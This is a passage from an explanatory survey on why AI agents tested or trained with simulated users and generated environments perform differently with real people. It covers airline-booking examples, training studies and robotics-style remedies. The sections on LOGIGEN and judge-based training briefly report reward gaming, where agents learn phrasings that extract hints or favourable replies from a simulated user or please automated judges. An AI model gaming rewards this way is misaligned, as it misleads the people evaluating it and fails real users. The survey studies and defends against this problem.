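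Some of the gap may come from the experiments. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of the failures with simulated users. A participant who reads a script can overlook a request that a customer with a real problem would remember. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to screen out participants who played their roles carelessly, but they acknowledge that playing a role differs from having a real need.

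### How cooperative users can favour the wrong agent

One of the airline tasks shows how a helpful simulated customer can hide an agent's mistake. The customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent finds a different reservation. A person playing the customer replied that it was the wrong one and refused to confirm the changes. When GPT-4o played the same customer and the reservation turned out to be for a trip between Seattle and Dallas, it apologised and asked for help finding the Chicago trip, but still told the agent to add three bags to the Seattle reservation.

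Suppose a developer has to choose between two versions of an airline agent. The quick version acts on the reservation number the customer gives. The careful version first asks the customer to confirm the route and date, and fails in 10% of conversations because the customer loses patience. Simulated customers give the right number 95% of the time and real ones 70% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

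| Version | Success with simulated customers | Success with real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 95% | 70% |
| Careful | 90% | 90% |

The wrong recommendation then comes about as follows.

1. The developer tests both versions on simulated customers and releases the quick one, with a forecast of 95%.
2. A real customer wants three bags on the Chicago trip but copies the number of another booking.
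3. The agent finds a valid reservation under that number and recommends adding the bags to it.
4. The customer assumes that the agent has checked the route, approves, and pays for bags on the wrong flight.

The careful version would have caught the mistake, but it lost the test because simulated customers seldom make that mistake.

The two comparisons with people do not show how often developers would choose the wrong agent, because each tested only one agent with people.

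### Assistants trained with simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared several assistants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small language model by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a general-purpose model told to play a person. Another was the same model after training on messages people had sent to chatbots. Other language models judged each conversation and supplied the reward.

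Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time. The judges' scores run from 0 to 100, and 50% in the last column would mean no preference.

| Assistant | Score with role-played user | Score with user trained on real messages | People's preference over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
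| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with user based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the assistant's score by 20 points, but people noticed no improvement. Testing only with that user would also have shown almost no difference between the two trained assistants, although people preferred the one trained on realistic messages 57.3% of the time. Testing with the simulated user based on real messages did show a difference, which grew as conversations got longer.

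Both assistants had the same judges and training method, so the simulated user explains the difference between them. It may not explain all of the missing improvement, since an assistant can also learn to please the judges. The assistants were small by current standards, and people tested them only on writing.

On a separate set of real chatbot requests, replacing the role-playing model with a stronger one brought no significant gain. A larger model trained on real messages did produce a better assistant.

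However, training on real messages does not guarantee a good simulated customer. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, which was trained on human chatbot conversations in much the same way, and found it less like real customers than most general-purpose models. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. They suggest that specialised models like this have trouble following complex instructions, which matters more in an airline task than in an open-ended chat.

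Simulated users can also lead to real improvements. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), tests with people confirmed the gains from UserRL, a system that trains agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents that practised with it did better with each of nine unfamiliar user models than agents that practised with GPT-5.5. But all nine were also simulators and could share errors.

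### Practice in generated environments

A language model can also simulate the tools and websites an agent uses. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained agents without access to the real tools, using responses that a language model invented. With this approach, developers don't have to build a working copy of every system.

Agents can apply what they learn in simulation outside it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used a language model to simulate 4,000 environments that were absent from the simulator's own training. Agents that practised in them gained 4.3 points on one benchmark and 7.1 on another. In a separate experiment, agents trained with simulated search reached 50.3%, more than agents trained with a live search engine. Some of the training used fictional worlds so that agents would not confuse invented facts with real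 ones.

Other projects combine simulated and real experience. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), agents practised first in a generated environment and then in the target environment. They outperformed agents trained only in the target environment by more than 40%, with less than 10% as much data from it. Practising in the target environment gives agents a chance to unlearn habits that work only in the simulator, as in the robot studies.

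*LOGIGEN* (2026) gives the clearest example of exploitation. It trained customer-service agents with a simulated user at two temperatures. At 0.1 the user was very predictable, and the agent's training reward rose faster and higher than at 1.0. But the agent trained at 0.1 got worse on a separate benchmark, while the other agent did not. Ha and Schmidhuber had found the same pattern in Doom, where agents scored high in a predictable simulator but failed in the actual game.

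*LOGIGEN* warns that agents can learn phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from a particular model. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes a related risk in which a simulated user agrees with the agent's mistakes and so rewards them.

*LOGIGEN* limits such exploits by simulating only the user. A working database carries out the agent's actions and enforces the business rules, and the reward depends on the final records. An agent that persuades the simulated customer that a refund has gone through gets no reward if the refund is missing from the database.

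### Remedies from robotics

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* that researchers working on language-model agents are rediscovering problems roboticists already know. The paper sorts the causes of the sim-to-real gap by the parts of the decision problem.

| Part | Example for a robot | Example for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A blocked or noisy camera | Typing errors, or a request in another language |
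| Action | A motor that responds late | Several tools with similar names |
| Transition | Friction that differs from the simulator's | A tool that times out or returns half an answer |
| Reward | A score that omits part of the goal | A score that ignores cost and waiting time |

In their main example, an agent may understand a request in Chinese and choose the right tool, but fill in a field in Chinese when the tool accepts only English. In the study they cite, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% for English requests to 28.5% for Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%.

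Liu and colleagues propose several borrowed remedies but do not test them. One is domain randomization, which varies the simulator during training. Another is a learned correction that turns clean simulated tool responses into realistic ones. A third is a filter that blocks invalid actions before the agent carries them out.

Two of the same researchers helped test domain randomization in *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark alters 199 simple tool tasks in 22 ways, modelled on problems that software developers had reported or researchers had studied. The team retrained one copy of a small model on altered tasks and another on unaltered ones. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each version lost when the test tasks were altered.

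| Part altered | Loss after clean training | Loss after varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Action | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Reward | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Transition | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The varied training included no tool failures, yet it reduced the loss they caused by about a quarter. After an error, the model gave up less often and tried again more often. It did not get better at choosing between tools with the same name.

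The category names can be misleading. The "reward" changes alter the names and descriptions of tools, including their advertised speed and cost, but not the scoring, so they are arguably changes to what the agent observes. The small loss under "observation" covers only typing errors and rewording, so it does not contradict the large effect of switching to Chinese.

That difference makes randomization harder to apply to language. An engineer can measure the friction of a few floors and choose a range around the results. A developer can vary how often a tool times out, but can't reduce the way a customer explains a problem to a single number, and a list of variations may omit ones that matter. The altered tasks in *AgentRobustBench* are also artificial, so the improvement does not show how much of the gap in actual use would close.

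For simulated users, the nearest equivalent is to give the model different personalities. Suh and colleagues did this and also started each conversation with a real person's first message. On the set of real requests, the assistant trained this way beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time. The figure was 55.4% after training with plain role-play and 68.4% after training with the simulated user based on real messages.

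Instructing a simulated user to vary its behavior can also make it less realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks it became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, and the average gap in success rate grew from 18 to 29 points.

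### Confidence and checks with people

Neither comparison of real and simulated customers measured whether the agent's stated confidence fell when the simulation was wrong. Both report an "expected calibration error", but they use the term for the average gap between success rates with simulated and real users, not for the usual gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. WebDreamer gives an action half a point for being on track, so its scores are not probabilities of success.

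A simulated user's satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for a confidence estimate. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same questionnaire as their human participants, it rated the agent 1.11 points higher than they did for seeming human, on a three-level scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, though it judged task success slightly more strictly.

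They recommend using simulated users to compare agents on many tasks, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Developers should report whether the agents rank in the same order with real people. In the airline example, even a small trial with real customers could show that the quick version often acts on the wrong reservation.
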